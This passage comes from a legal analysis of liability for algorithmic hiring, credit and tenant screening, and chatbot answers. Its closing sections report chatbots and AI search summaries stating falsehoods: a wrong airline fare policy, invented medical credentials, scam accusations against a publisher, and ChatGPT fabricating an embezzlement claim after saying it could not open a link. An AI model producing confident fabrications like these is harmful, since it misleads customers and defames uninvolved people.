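The plaintiffs later added claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act (FEHA). Press reports date and describe the decision on those claims differently, largely because Lin reached it in stages. On 6 March 2026 she dismissed some of the California claims because they lacked a connection with the state, and gave the plaintiffs until 27 March to amend, as HR Dive reported. Some coverage treated that order as significant, but Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* sums up the result as "not much, carry on".

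On 27 May, Lin said her tentative view was that the California act applied (MLex, *Workday likely must defend AI hiring-discrimination allegations, US judge says*, 2026). At a hearing on 15 June, she called Workday's opposing argument "odd" because it would expose a Californian company to the laws of all 50 states and of other countries (Law360, *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*).

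The decision is document 360 on the court's docket, dated 22 June 2026. *Workday must face nationwide discrimination claims over AI tools* (Miller, 2026) reported it the same day. The headline describes the allegations accurately, but the court had not certified a nationwide class. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) gives the fullest account of the order. The California claims survived because the plaintiffs alleged that Workday designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters, so applicants in other states can use the California act too. One plaintiff's disability claim, which alleges that the tools can pick up signs of illness such as medical leave, also survived. Lin dismissed another plaintiff's claim of discrimination against Asian Americans and struck out a theory that Workday was liable for screening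 its own job applicants. In both cases, the plaintiffs had not had permission to add them.

The most useful part of the ruling for future claimants concerns whether Workday can be liable for its own conduct. Workday argued that an agent's liability under the act must depend on its customer's. Lin disagreed, relying on the Supreme Court of California's *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks Medical Group* (2023), a case about a company that did medical screening for employers. Under *Raines*, a business that acts as an employer's agent is liable for its own conduct, so the plaintiffs need not prove that any particular employer discriminated.

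Workday also asked to appeal immediately on whether job applicants, as opposed to employees, can bring disparate impact claims under the ADEA. Federal appeals courts in Chicago and Atlanta have said they cannot. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused permission in July 2026, so the Ninth Circuit probably won't consider the question until the case ends. If it then agrees with those courts, the federal age claims will fail regardless of what the software did.

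### Who holds the evidence

On 29 May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler made a discovery order that may affect the outcome more than the June ruling. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*, report that she let Workday withhold the results of its own bias tests because its lawyers had selected the data and the tests were run to obtain legal advice. Workday did not waive the privilege by telling the public in an "AI Fact Sheet" that it tests for bias. A vendor can therefore advertise its testing and keep the results from the people who sue it, at least until it relies on those results in court.

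Beeler also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data. The customer contracts let Workday release such data under a court order, and in 2025 Lin had thought that Workday could probably access it to send notices. Beeler held that Workday still did not control the data, because it had no right to demand it from its customers. The plaintiffs had already subpoenaed employers, some of which had told them to ask Workday.

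The plaintiffs did win access to one category of documents. Workday uses the same tools on its own job applicants, so it must produce the workforce statistics it reports to the government and its records as a federal contractor. These documents are relevant to whether Workday knew of demographic gaps.

The plaintiffs asked for class certification in September 2026 (Dayton's BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026)). Workday opposed it on 10 November and moved to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company says there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of them. It says the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation and did not analyse age, because the data contains no ages. It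 also says the plaintiffs report the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

That comparison weakens the inference that Lin drew in 2024 from Mobley's unbroken run of rejections, but it doesn't show that the software was unbiased. People join such a suit because employers keep turning them down, so they would report rejections from both groups of employers even if the software were biased. A fair test would compare how older and younger applicants fared at the 112 employers and, separately, at the 500. That would require applicants' ages, or a stand-in such as graduation year, from records spread over hundreds of companies. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. As of November 2026, no court had found that Workday's software disadvantaged anyone.

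### The federal retreat and Chang's defence of the agent theory

The EEOC filed a brief supporting Mobley in April 2024. In January 2025, under the new administration, it took its guidance on AI in hiring off its website. An executive order in April 2025 directed federal agencies to give disparate impact enforcement low priority, and in December the Justice Department repealed its own disparate impact rules for organisations that receive federal money.

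None of this changed the employment statutes. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and a president cannot repeal it by order. Applicants can still sue, but they must pay for the statisticians and subpoenas themselves, and a federal investigator is unlikely to have gathered the records first. The executive order does not concern intentional discrimination, so it affects cases like *iTutorGroup* less.

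The change of policy matters more if the courts had been relying on the EEOC's view of the law. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, decided two weeks before Lin's July 2024 order, the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. Workday used that decision against the age claims, and Lin rejected the argument in March 2026. Chang expects defendants to make the same argument against the agent theory, and argues that they will fail. When Congress uses an established legal term without defining it, courts assume that Congress intended the common-law meaning. Title VII does not define "agent", so the American Law Institute's Restatement supplies the meaning and the EEOC's opinion is unnecessary. Lin's 2024 order supports Chang, since Lin reasoned from the statutes and earlier cases without deferring to the EEOC.

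The common-law definition also poses a problem, because an agent must act under the principal's control and an employer cannot see how Workday's model reaches a score. Chang answers that the *right* to control is enough, even if unused, and that employers keep it because they can switch features off, audit the results, overrule a score or end the contract. The Restatement does say that someone can be an agent even if the principal lacks control over their professional judgment. But customers of almost any online service can turn off features and cancel, so Chang's test would exclude hardly any vendor. The plaintiffs may have a better argument in Workday's insistence that each customer configures the tools, since that looks more like giving instructions.

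Lin's reasoning makes this harder. She had to distinguish *Miller v. Maxwell's*, in which the Ninth Circuit held that individual supervisors are not liable under Title VII, and she did so partly because Workday was not alleged to be under its customers' tight control. A judge who follows Chang in relying on the Restatement could use that point against her.

*Miller* also creates a difficulty that Chang does not fully answer. Supervisors are agents under ordinary common law, so if "any agent" is read literally, they should be liable too. Lin argues that Congress wanted to spare individuals with limited resources, which is sensible but relies more on the statute's purpose than on its text. A strictly textualist court might decide that the phrase only makes employers liable for their agents' acts, as Workday contends. In *Raines*, the Supreme Court of California drew the same line as Lin, which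 helps claimants under state law but does not bind a federal court interpreting Title VII.

Chang would decide whether a vendor is an agent by how much weight its outputs carry. Under this test, a vendor is an agent if its software rejects applicants before anyone reviews them, but not if it only supplies a searchable database. A vendor whose software only recommends is an agent if recruiters nearly always follow the recommendations. The test is sensible for a single applicant, but it could hurt a large group suing together. If Workday is an agent only where recruiters nearly always follow its scores, a court may have to examine recruiters employer by employer, which is Workday's main argument against class treatment. Lin's 2025 order avoided this by treating the weight each employer gave the scores as irrelevant to whether the collective could proceed.

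### California's rules and the Eightfold suit

California adopted the agent theory in regulations that took effect in October 2025. They treat a person or company as an employer's agent if it does work on the employer's behalf that employers have usually done themselves, even when software makes some or all of the decisions. The agreement between Lin, the regulators and Mobley's lawyers is weaker evidence that the theory is sound than Chang suggests, because the regulators finished their text and the lawyers wrote their current complaint after Lin's order, and could have borrowed from it.

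The regulations also make evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant to a claim or a defence, and require employers to keep data from these systems for four years. An employer that relies on its tests in its defence will have to show them to the other side, so it cannot easily use a privilege ruling like Beeler's to withhold them. The records would also help claimants who find out late that software scored them.

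Eightfold's software scores candidates for recruiters. The plaintiffs in *Kistler v. Eightfold AI* avoided the disputes over agents and statistics by suing under the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act and a similar California statute. They filed in a California state court on 20 January 2026. The federal act covers reports that companies compile about people for employers, lenders and landlords. Before obtaining such a report, an employer must tell the applicant and get written permission. Before rejecting the applicant because of it, the employer must supply a copy, and the applicant can dispute mistakes.

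Chang suggests that the lawyers chose this route because Eightfold only recommends candidates, which makes it harder to classify as an agent. Another likely advantage, judging by the Workday litigation, is that the Eightfold plaintiffs do not need other applicants' ages or evidence that the scores were biased. They have to prove that Eightfold is in the business of supplying consumer reports, that its scores count as such reports, and that the required notices never came. Eightfold's best defence is probably that it only processes an employer's own applicant files, as other recruiting software does. If the plaintiffs win, applicants would gain the right to see and correct what the software used, but the employer could still reject them once it had followed the procedure.

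## Bringing a claim over automated credit and tenant screening

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a 1974 federal statute, bans discrimination in lending and gives rejected applicants a right to specific reasons, a right that rejected job applicants mostly lack. Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes and can amend, contains the details. Creditors give the reasons in a letter called an adverse action notice, which they generally must also send when they close a customer's account or worsen its terms.

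The duty to give reasons for refusing credit falls on the creditor, meaning roughly anyone who regularly takes part in credit decisions. An applicant who sues over a notice has to prove that the creditor refused the application and that the reasons were missing, vague or untrue. The court doesn't have to decide whose act the score was, because a lender that buys its scores from a vendor owes the same notice as one that employs a loan officer. So credit law rarely needs the instrument rule or any other doctrine of attribution.

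An applicant who wins can recover actual losses, lawyers' fees and, from a private lender, punitive damages of up to $10,000. Actual losses may be hard to prove, since a better denial letter might not have led to a loan.

Regulation B has one excuse similar to the "it was the tool" defence. A creditor is not liable for a faulty notice if the fault was a mechanical, electronic or clerical error that it did not intend and had reasonable procedures to prevent. A printer error that drops the notice's second page would probably qualify. If a lender's system could never produce the true reason for a decision, the lender would struggle to call that an error, because the system worked as the lender had set it up.

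### Three letters to the same applicant

Suppose Mr Haddad applies for a $12,000 loan. The lender's model estimates the chance that he will default from several hundred variables, including his bank transactions, and the lender refuses anyone above 8%. The model puts him at 11%. The lender might send any of these explanations:

- Letter A: "Our automated system reviewed your application, and your score did not meet our lending standards."
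- Letter B: "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested."
- Letter C: "Our main reasons were that you took three credit card cash advances in the past 60 days, that your bank balance was below $100 in nine of the past twelve weeks, and that you have been in your job for only five months."

Letter A fails. Under Regulation B, it is not enough to refer to internal standards or to a failure to reach a qualifying score. Letter B is a standard phrase from the CFPB's own sample form and would be fine if it were true. Here Mr Haddad's income did not count against him, so the letter fails too, although he has no obvious way of finding that out. Letter C should pass if its reasons are the real ones. (The full notice must also include some standard information, such as a statement of his rights under the Act.)

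To write Letter C, the lender has to know which variables mattered. The official commentary on Regulation B accepts several methods, one of which compares the applicant with people who only just qualified. The result for Mr Haddad might look like this:

| Factor | Mr Haddad | Effect on his estimated risk, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Recent cash advances | Three in 60 days | +1.9 |
| Bank balance | Below $100 in nine of twelve weeks | +1.2 |
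| Time in current job | Five months | +0.6 |
| Share of credit limits in use | 20% | −0.7 |
| Difference from an applicant at 8% | | +3.0 |

With a scorecard, which adds up points for each answer, this subtraction is exact. In a complex model, the effect of one variable depends on the others, so five months in a job may matter a lot for someone with a low balance and hardly at all for someone with savings. Lenders therefore use separate software to estimate each variable's contribution, and two such programs can rank the reasons differently. A lender could send a letter as specific as Letter C and still be wrong about which variables led to Mr Haddad's refusal.

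### The CFPB's two circulars

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB interpreted the law to require creditors to give specific reasons for refusing credit, even when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. It also warned that explanations generated after the fact only approximate the model, and that creditors must be able to check the approximation. Under that interpretation, a lender cannot lawfully use a model to refuse people if it cannot explain the refusals.

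A second CFPB circular, 2023-03, issued in September 2023, dealt with letters like Letter B. Lenders had been choosing the nearest phrase on the sample form. The circular said that the form's list was only illustrative and that a creditor must write its own reason if none of the listed ones fits. If an algorithm turned someone down because of their profession, giving the reason as "insufficient projected income" would probably be unlawful. A lender that cut a credit limit because of where the customer shopped would probably have to say more than "purchasing history".

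The CFPB withdrew the 2022 circular on 12 May 2025, and a lawyer citing the 2023 one should check its status first. Neither circular created the duty, though, and withdrawing guidance does not amend the statute or the regulation. Letter A was unlawful before the CFPB issued either circular and still is. Applicants did lose a federal agency's written view that complexity is no excuse, which a judge might have found persuasive.

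### Regulation B after July 2026

The CFPB has gone much further on discrimination. Regulation B had recognised disparate impact, as the "effects test", since 1977. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that a final rule published on 22 April 2026 removes the test and states that ECOA does not recognise disparate impact. The CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed, with effect from 21 July 2026. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the CFPB had already stopped using disparate impact in its own supervision and enforcement and was looking instead for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, by the consumer advocacy group NCLC, links the change to the April 2025 executive order that also affected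 employment cases.

Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether courts will accept the new reading. Since *Loper Bright*, they do not have to defer to the CFPB. The CFPB's best argument is that ECOA has no phrase like the one the Supreme Court relied on in 2015 when it allowed disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. That phrase, about making housing unavailable, describes a result. But the agencies in charge of ECOA had read it to allow disparate impact claims for nearly fifty years, and the old regulation cited ECOA's legislative history.

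A borrower who persuades a court that the CFPB's rule is wrong may still not recover damages, because ECOA protects creditors that follow an official regulation in good faith, even if a court later strikes it down. A lender sued over a loan it refused in late 2026 will raise this defense. The defense does not cover an inadequate notice of the reasons for refusal, because the rule leaves the duty to give them in place.

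Disparate impact claims also survive outside ECOA. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) points out that mortgage lenders still face them under the Fair Housing Act and that state laws are unchanged. The borrowers who lose most are therefore those with credit cards, car loans or personal loans in states without their own disparate impact law.

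### Massachusetts and Earnest Operations

Massachusetts used its own law in 2025 to reach a settlement with Earnest Operations, an online lender that makes and refinances student loans. On 10 July, the state's Attorney General announced that Earnest would pay $2.5 million (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025)). The agreement, Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, sets out the allegations. Earnest denies all of them, and no court tested them.

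Earnest's refinancing model was a scorecard whose variables and weights people had chosen. Until September 2017 one of the variables was the Cohort Default Rate, a federal figure for how often a college's former students default on their loans. An applicant with a perfect record could therefore lose points because other people from the same college had defaulted. The Attorney General alleged that using this rate made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white ones to be refused or to pay more. The company's models also used the rank of the applicant's school and the type of degree.

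Earnest also used "knockout rules" to refuse people before the model assessed their ability to repay. Until June 2023, one such rule excluded every applicant who had neither citizenship nor a green card. Attributing that rule to the company requires no theory of machine behaviour.

The most instructive allegations concern the notices. When employees refused an application by hand, they picked the reasons from a drop-down menu. At various times the menu lacked some of the educational variables that the models scored, so an employee who needed one of those reasons picked a different one. Earnest later used a model to generate the reasons automatically. When that model failed to produce a specific reason, an employee had to work out why the lending model had refused the applicant, without being able to see how it had reached that decision. On these allegations, Earnest routinely sent notices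 like Letter B, and the inadvertent error excuse would not cover them.

The Attorney General did not treat human judgement as a safeguard. Earnest's written policies required a senior credit officer or a credit committee to approve any exception to the model's recommendations. In practice, until 2018, underwriters could override the model on their own, for example by offering better terms to someone with a job at a leading law firm. Earnest had no written policy on when they should do this, and people in similar financial circumstances sometimes got different outcomes. According to the allegations, Earnest then designed its model for new student loans partly to replicate those refinancing decisions, and never tested its models for disparate impact.

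Under the agreement, Earnest must test its models every year, stop using the Cohort Default Rate and school rank, and use interpretable models. It must also have methods for checking the accuracy of each reason on every notice, which is more than Regulation B expressly requires. The Attorney General alleged that using the Cohort Default Rate violated ECOA and, separately, was an unfair practice under the state's consumer protection statute. The new Regulation B undermines the ECOA claim in later cases, but the state can still bring the unfairness claim.

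### When the scorer is not the lender: SCHUFA

European data protection law reached the same explanation by a different route, because the person refused there had nobody who could provide it. SCHUFA, a private company, supplies credit scores on most adults in Germany. A lender refused a borrower, known in the case as OQ, after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. When OQ asked how it had reached the score, SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the variables and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

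Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. On 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that calculating a credit score is itself such a decision where the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused loans to people with low scores.

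The Court's main reason was to avoid a gap in protection. The GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to provide that information. The bank would have to, but could not, because SCHUFA had not told it how the score worked. And if a bank employee signed the refusal, the bank could deny that the decision was automated at all.

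The ruling does more than require an explanation, because Article 22 prohibits these decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards permits them, or the person has explicitly consented. The Court left it to the German court to decide whether a German statute on scoring met the conditions. It also set no threshold for when a lender draws "strongly" on a score. A bank that weighs the score against payslips and sometimes lends to low scorers can fairly argue that it does not. Evidence of how often it departs from the score would probably settle the question.

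American law avoids the gap at issue in SCHUFA by making the lender responsible for knowing the reasons behind a credit score. Under ECOA, a bank cannot excuse itself by saying that only its vendor understands the score, so it has to buy scores that come with reasons.

### What the scorer must explain: Dun & Bradstreet Austria

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated CK's creditworthiness as insufficient in an automated assessment. CK asked for an explanation, and the dispute over how much the agency had to disclose reached the Court of Justice as case C-203/22.

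The Court ruled on 27 February 2025 that the agency must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data about them would have changed the result. If the agency claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests. National law may not rule out access in advance for every case involving trade secrets.

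Mr Haddad would learn more from a European explanation than from Letter C. If the effects in his table simply add up, removing the cash advances would lower his estimated risk from 11% to 9.1%, and he would still not qualify. If his bank balance had also stayed healthy, the figure would be 7.9% and he would have got the loan. In a complex model the lender would have to rerun the calculation to be sure. Regulation B requires a creditor to name the factors but not to explain how they affected the result.

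### SafeRent and the landlord who could not override the score

American tenants are in much the same position as OQ when a landlord relies on a screening company's report. A landlord that turns someone down because of a screening report must name the company and tell the applicant that they can get a copy of their file and dispute mistakes. But ECOA's duty to give specific reasons covers credit and does not generally apply to an ordinary refusal to rent.

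Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, had a housing voucher that covered about 69% of her rent. In May 2022 she sued SafeRent Solutions, whose software had scored her, and Metropolitan Management Group, which had rejected her application. The SafeRent Score runs from 200 to 800 and uses records such as credit history, bankruptcies and evictions. According to the complaint, it ignored vouchers, so Ms Louis was scored as if she had to pay the full rent herself. The complaint also alleged that relying on credit history would tend to lower the scores of Black and Hispanic applicants, because the median credit score was 612 for Black consumers, 661 for Hispanic consumers and 725 for white consumers.

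SafeRent argued that the Fair Housing Act did not apply to it because landlords make the housing decisions. Kelley (2023), in *Memorandum and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, rejected that argument at the motion-to-dismiss stage. The Act makes it unlawful to "otherwise make unavailable" a home on a protected ground, which covers results and is not limited to landlords. The plaintiffs alleged that landlords chose a minimum score without knowing how SafeRent calculated it, and could not change the algorithm. When Ms Louis offered references, Metropolitan replied that it took no appeals and "cannot override the outcome of the Tenant Screening". Judge Kelley found it plausible that SafeRent determined who qualified for a home. She let the claims under the Act and the state's anti-discrimination law continue against both defendants, and dismissed the consumer protection claims against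 SafeRent.

The plaintiffs then settled with SafeRent, which denied wrongdoing. Under the *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024), SafeRent would pay up to $2.275 million, with $1.175 million covering the class and the cost of running the settlement, and up to $1.1 million going to the plaintiffs' lawyers. The *Final Approval Order* (2024) of the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts, signed on 20 November 2024, dismissed the claims against SafeRent and barred anyone from using the settlement as evidence of its liability.

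The settlement's changes to SafeRent's practices may matter more than the $2.3 million. Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent’s $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024) reports that for five years SafeRent must require landlords who ask for a score to certify that the applicant has no voucher. *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions, LLC* (Pignato, 2025) describes an exception to the ban on recommendations for voucher holders if the company has validated the model. Landlords therefore have to judge voucher holders without a SafeRent score unless somebody has checked that the model works for those applicants.

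### CoreLogic and the landlord who set the criteria

The same screening company, under its earlier name, CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, won a similar case that went to trial. Its CrimSAFE program searched criminal records for landlords. Carmen Arroyo wanted her son Mikhail, who had suffered a brain injury, to move in with her in Connecticut. In April 2016 the building's manager, WinnResidential, ran his name through CrimSAFE, which returned "Record(s) Found". The leasing agent told her he had been refused. Months later she learned the record was a pending shoplifting charge in Pennsylvania, which was later withdrawn. Ten days after a hearing before the state's human rights commission, WinnResidential let him move in, and it settled with her.

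Ms Arroyo also sued CoreLogic, arguing that refusing people because of criminal records had a disparate impact on Hispanic applicants. After a ten-day trial without a jury, the district court ruled for CoreLogic on the housing claims in July 2023. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit affirmed the ruling in *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols* on 20 February 2026, though partly for different reasons.

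The appeals court agreed with Judge Kelley that the Fair Housing Act excludes no class of defendant, so a screening company can be liable. But the claimant must prove that the company's conduct was the proximate cause of the refusal, meaning that the harm followed at the first step after that conduct. Foreseeability alone is not enough. WinnResidential had chosen which offences counted, how far back to look, who could see the full record, what message came with a match, and whether to refuse the applicant. By default, every CrimSAFE user could see the full record, but WinnResidential had hidden it from its own leasing staff. The refusal therefore came several decisions after CoreLogic supplied the program.

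Ms Arroyo also relied on the cat's paw rule from *Staub*, the hospital technician's case. The court replied that this rule applies when the decision-maker is a mere conduit for somebody else's bias, whereas CoreLogic had supplied accurate records that matched WinnResidential's own criteria. That reply is convincing about CoreLogic's motives but less convincing about how the refusal happened. The leasing agent ignored the message to check whether the record was relevant, and WinnResidential told the commission that it did not know the facts behind such findings because it trusted CoreLogic's reports. Hardly anyone at WinnResidential seems to have exercised judgement over Mikhail's application before refusing it. But that is a reason to hold WinnResidential responsible, and in *Staub* the employer was liable, not the person who had supplied the biased report.

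The court also threw out the claim of the Connecticut Fair Housing Center, a non-profit that sued alongside Ms Arroyo, because spending money to oppose CoreLogic did not give it standing to sue. The court reversed the only award against CoreLogic, which was $1,000 in statutory damages plus punitive damages under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. CoreLogic had at first demanded a power of attorney that Mikhail was not capable of giving. It later agreed to accept his mother's court certificate instead, but she never sent a copy with a visible seal.

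### Whether to sue the screening company

The three screening cases differ mainly in who decided what counted against the applicant.

| | CrimSAFE | SafeRent Score | SCHUFA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the factors | The landlord | SafeRent | SCHUFA |
| What the customer chose | The offences, the time limits and the final decision | A minimum score and, at least formally, the final decision | Whether to lend |
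| Legal question | Did the company cause the refusal? | Could the company be liable under the Fair Housing Act? | Was the score itself a decision? |
| Result | No, after a trial and appeal | Yes, if the allegations were true; then a settlement | Yes, where the lender draws strongly on it |

Judge Lin drew a similar line in *Mobley v. Workday* between software that carries out an employer's criteria and software that makes its own assessment. On that approach, SafeRent is much more exposed to liability for its score than for its CrimSAFE product. A landlord using CrimSAFE chooses what to screen for, such as shoplifting charges from the past seven years, while a landlord who asks for a score of at least 600 relies on SafeRent's view of what makes a good tenant.

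But the Second Circuit's test could defeat a claim like Ms Louis's. Her landlord picked the minimum score, and SafeRent could argue that this decision came between its algorithm and the refusal. The other named plaintiff, Monica Douglas, won her appeal to a different landlord, so at least one landlord could depart from the score. A claimant would want proof that landlords followed the recommendation almost every time and had no practical way of questioning it. Massachusetts is outside the Second Circuit, so the CoreLogic ruling does not bind judges there.

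The landlord is usually the safer defendant for a tenant to sue, because the landlord refused the tenant and so the causation problem does not arise. The screening company is worth adding if it chose the factors, or if the tenant wants to change how it scores people in many buildings. Either way, the tenant's lawyer should ask early for the landlord's settings in the program, the screening company's instructions to landlords, and a count of how often the landlord accepted applicants the report had marked for refusal.

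## Holding a company to what its chatbot said

A chatbot's answer goes straight to the customer, often before anyone at the company has read it. A claimant can therefore rarely show that an employee adopted the answer, but under the instrument rule it is still the company's text. Finding a claim that fits is harder, because different rules apply to misinforming a customer, making a false statement about someone else, and making a promise.

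### Wrong information given to a customer

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto, and asked its chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that a passenger who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page on the airline's site with the correct policy, which did not cover requests made after the trip. Moffatt bought a flight out for C$794.98 and one back for C$845.38, and applied for the reduced rate the day after buying the second ticket. Air Canada refused, although an employee later conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

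In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal treated the complaint as negligent misrepresentation, though Moffatt, who had no lawyer, had not used the term. The claimant must show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that they reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result.

Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Taken literally, this would also have excused it for what its human staff said. The well-known phrase describing the chatbot as "a separate legal entity" is the tribunal member's paraphrase of the argument, which he called "a remarkable submission". In his view, a chatbot is just part of the website, and the airline is responsible for everything on it.

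The airline had a better argument on reliance, because the chatbot's reply linked to the right answer. The tribunal member disagreed, saying that a customer had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another and should not have to check one against the other.

The finding of negligence has the least support. Air Canada gave no information about how the chatbot worked, so the tribunal had little evidence beyond the contradiction between the chatbot's reply and the page it linked to. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that courts may be moving towards strict liability for what a company's chatbot tells consumers on the company's own site. That describes the effect of *Moffatt* fairly well, but an airline that produced its test results and a record of corrections would at least have had an argument against negligence.

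The tribunal awarded C$650.88, the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the flights would have cost at the bereavement fare, which an employee had quoted by phone as about C$380 each way. (The decision's figures for fares and taxes come to C$670.88, so the tribunal seems to have made two addition errors that cost Moffatt C$20.) Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02. The award in effect gave Moffatt the discount the chatbot had described, but it did not enforce a promise. A customer who knew the real rule could presumably have asked for the reduced fare before flying.

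The decision has little authority. The tribunal hears small claims, decided this one from written submissions, and may accept evidence that a court would not. An employee represented Air Canada, which relied on its tariff (its published conditions) without producing the relevant part. Business Law Today points out that this is not a court decision, and Hedley (2024), in a mailing-list message titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, thought the problem "only rather superficially analyzed". Moffatt could enforce the order through the provincial court, but no other judge has to follow it. DLA Piper knew of no similar American decision as of June 2026. Most American states recognise negligent misrepresentation, though some, including New York, require a closer relationship than an ordinary sale creates.

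A higher court has since rejected a more careful version of the airline's defence. Aesthetify, a German company offering cosmetic treatments, had a chatbot that wrongly described the company's two managing doctors as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW, which has published the judgment, sued under unfair competition law, so it did not need a customer who had lost money. Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, and that an outside firm had built it and trained it only on Aesthetify's own accurate texts.

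The Higher Regional Court of Hamm held on 12 May 2026 that the chatbot's answers were Aesthetify's own conduct, because the company set the limits within which the chatbot worked, even if it did not control individual answers. The court's evidence was that the false answers stopped after Aesthetify responded to the complaint by adding an instruction to the prompt and a filter for the German word for a specialist doctor. An American federal court would not admit a later repair to prove negligence, but could admit it to prove control if the company disputed having control. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, and in June CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) listed the ruling as not final.

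### False statements about somebody else

When a chatbot's output falsely states that someone committed fraud, that person usually hasn't asked the chatbot anything, seen its warnings or relied on its answers. So their claim depends on how other people would understand the text and, in some countries, on whether the company was careless.

On 28 May 2026 a regional court in Munich ordered Google to stop spreading false allegations about a publishing house and one of its subsidiaries. The allegations appeared in an AI Overview, a summary that Google's search engine shows along with its links. According to the judgment, LG München I (2026), when someone typed the name of the publisher's online shop, Google suggested adding the German word for a scam. In January the overview for that search began with "Yes" and described subscription traps, changing company names and ignored letters. It connected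 the publisher with unrelated businesses. The first source it listed was a law firm's warning that did not concern the publisher.

Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information. In Germany, a search engine operator generally has to act against a result only after someone tells it of an obvious violation, because people need search engines to use the internet and operators cannot check every page in advance.

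The court held that the overview was Google's own statement. The AI had summarised the results in its own words and under its own headings, including one on what readers should do, and some of the allegations appeared on none of the linked pages. Google had introduced the AI, and only Google could influence its algorithms. It could also check an overview against the linked pages without contacting their authors, and people don't need overviews to search the internet. The judges saw a gap in protection like the one in SCHUFA. The publisher could not sue the linked pages' authors over accusations they had never made, so if Google only had to act on obvious violations, some victims would have no remedy.

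Google also argued that users know not to trust AI answers blindly and can follow the links. The court replied that a speaker remains liable for a false statement even if readers could disprove it with further research. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper front pages, because some people read no further, and the overview was just as complete in itself. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link. The overview contained no notice that it might be unreliable, although a menu beside it opened some further explanation. The judgment therefore does not decide whether a prominent warning inside the overview would have changed the outcome, though the court's point about checking links would count against relying on one.

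The publisher had also complained on 2 February, by letter and email and then through Google's online form, and a similar overview was still appearing on 10 February. The court considered whether Google's duty to check might arise only after a complaint, but did not have to decide. By the hearing, Google's system was producing a different text, with a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious business. The court granted the injunction anyway, because Google had not given a binding undertaking and could not rule out a recurrence. It refused only two of the publisher's requests, one about an alleged link with a debt collector, which the publisher had not shown to be untrue, and one about wording that the overview did not contain.

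This is an interim order, with fines of up to €250,000 for each breach. Google said it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (12 June 2026), and no appeal ruling appears to have followed. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) compares the decision with LG Berlin II (2026), issued a few days later. The Berlin case concerned a perfume company's trade mark and unfair competition claims over AI-generated content about imitation scents, rather than defamation.

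### Why OpenAI won in Georgia

Mark Walters, an American radio host who campaigns for gun rights, sued OpenAI over an answer that only one person is known to have read. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, was researching a lawsuit brought by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group that both he and Walters were associated with. When he pasted in parts of the complaint, ChatGPT summarised them accurately. He then gave it a link. ChatGPT first replied that it could not open the link, but after repeated attempts it produced a summary that said Walters was accused of embezzling the foundation's money. The real complaint did not accuse him of this. Riehl found within about 90 minutes that the summary was false.

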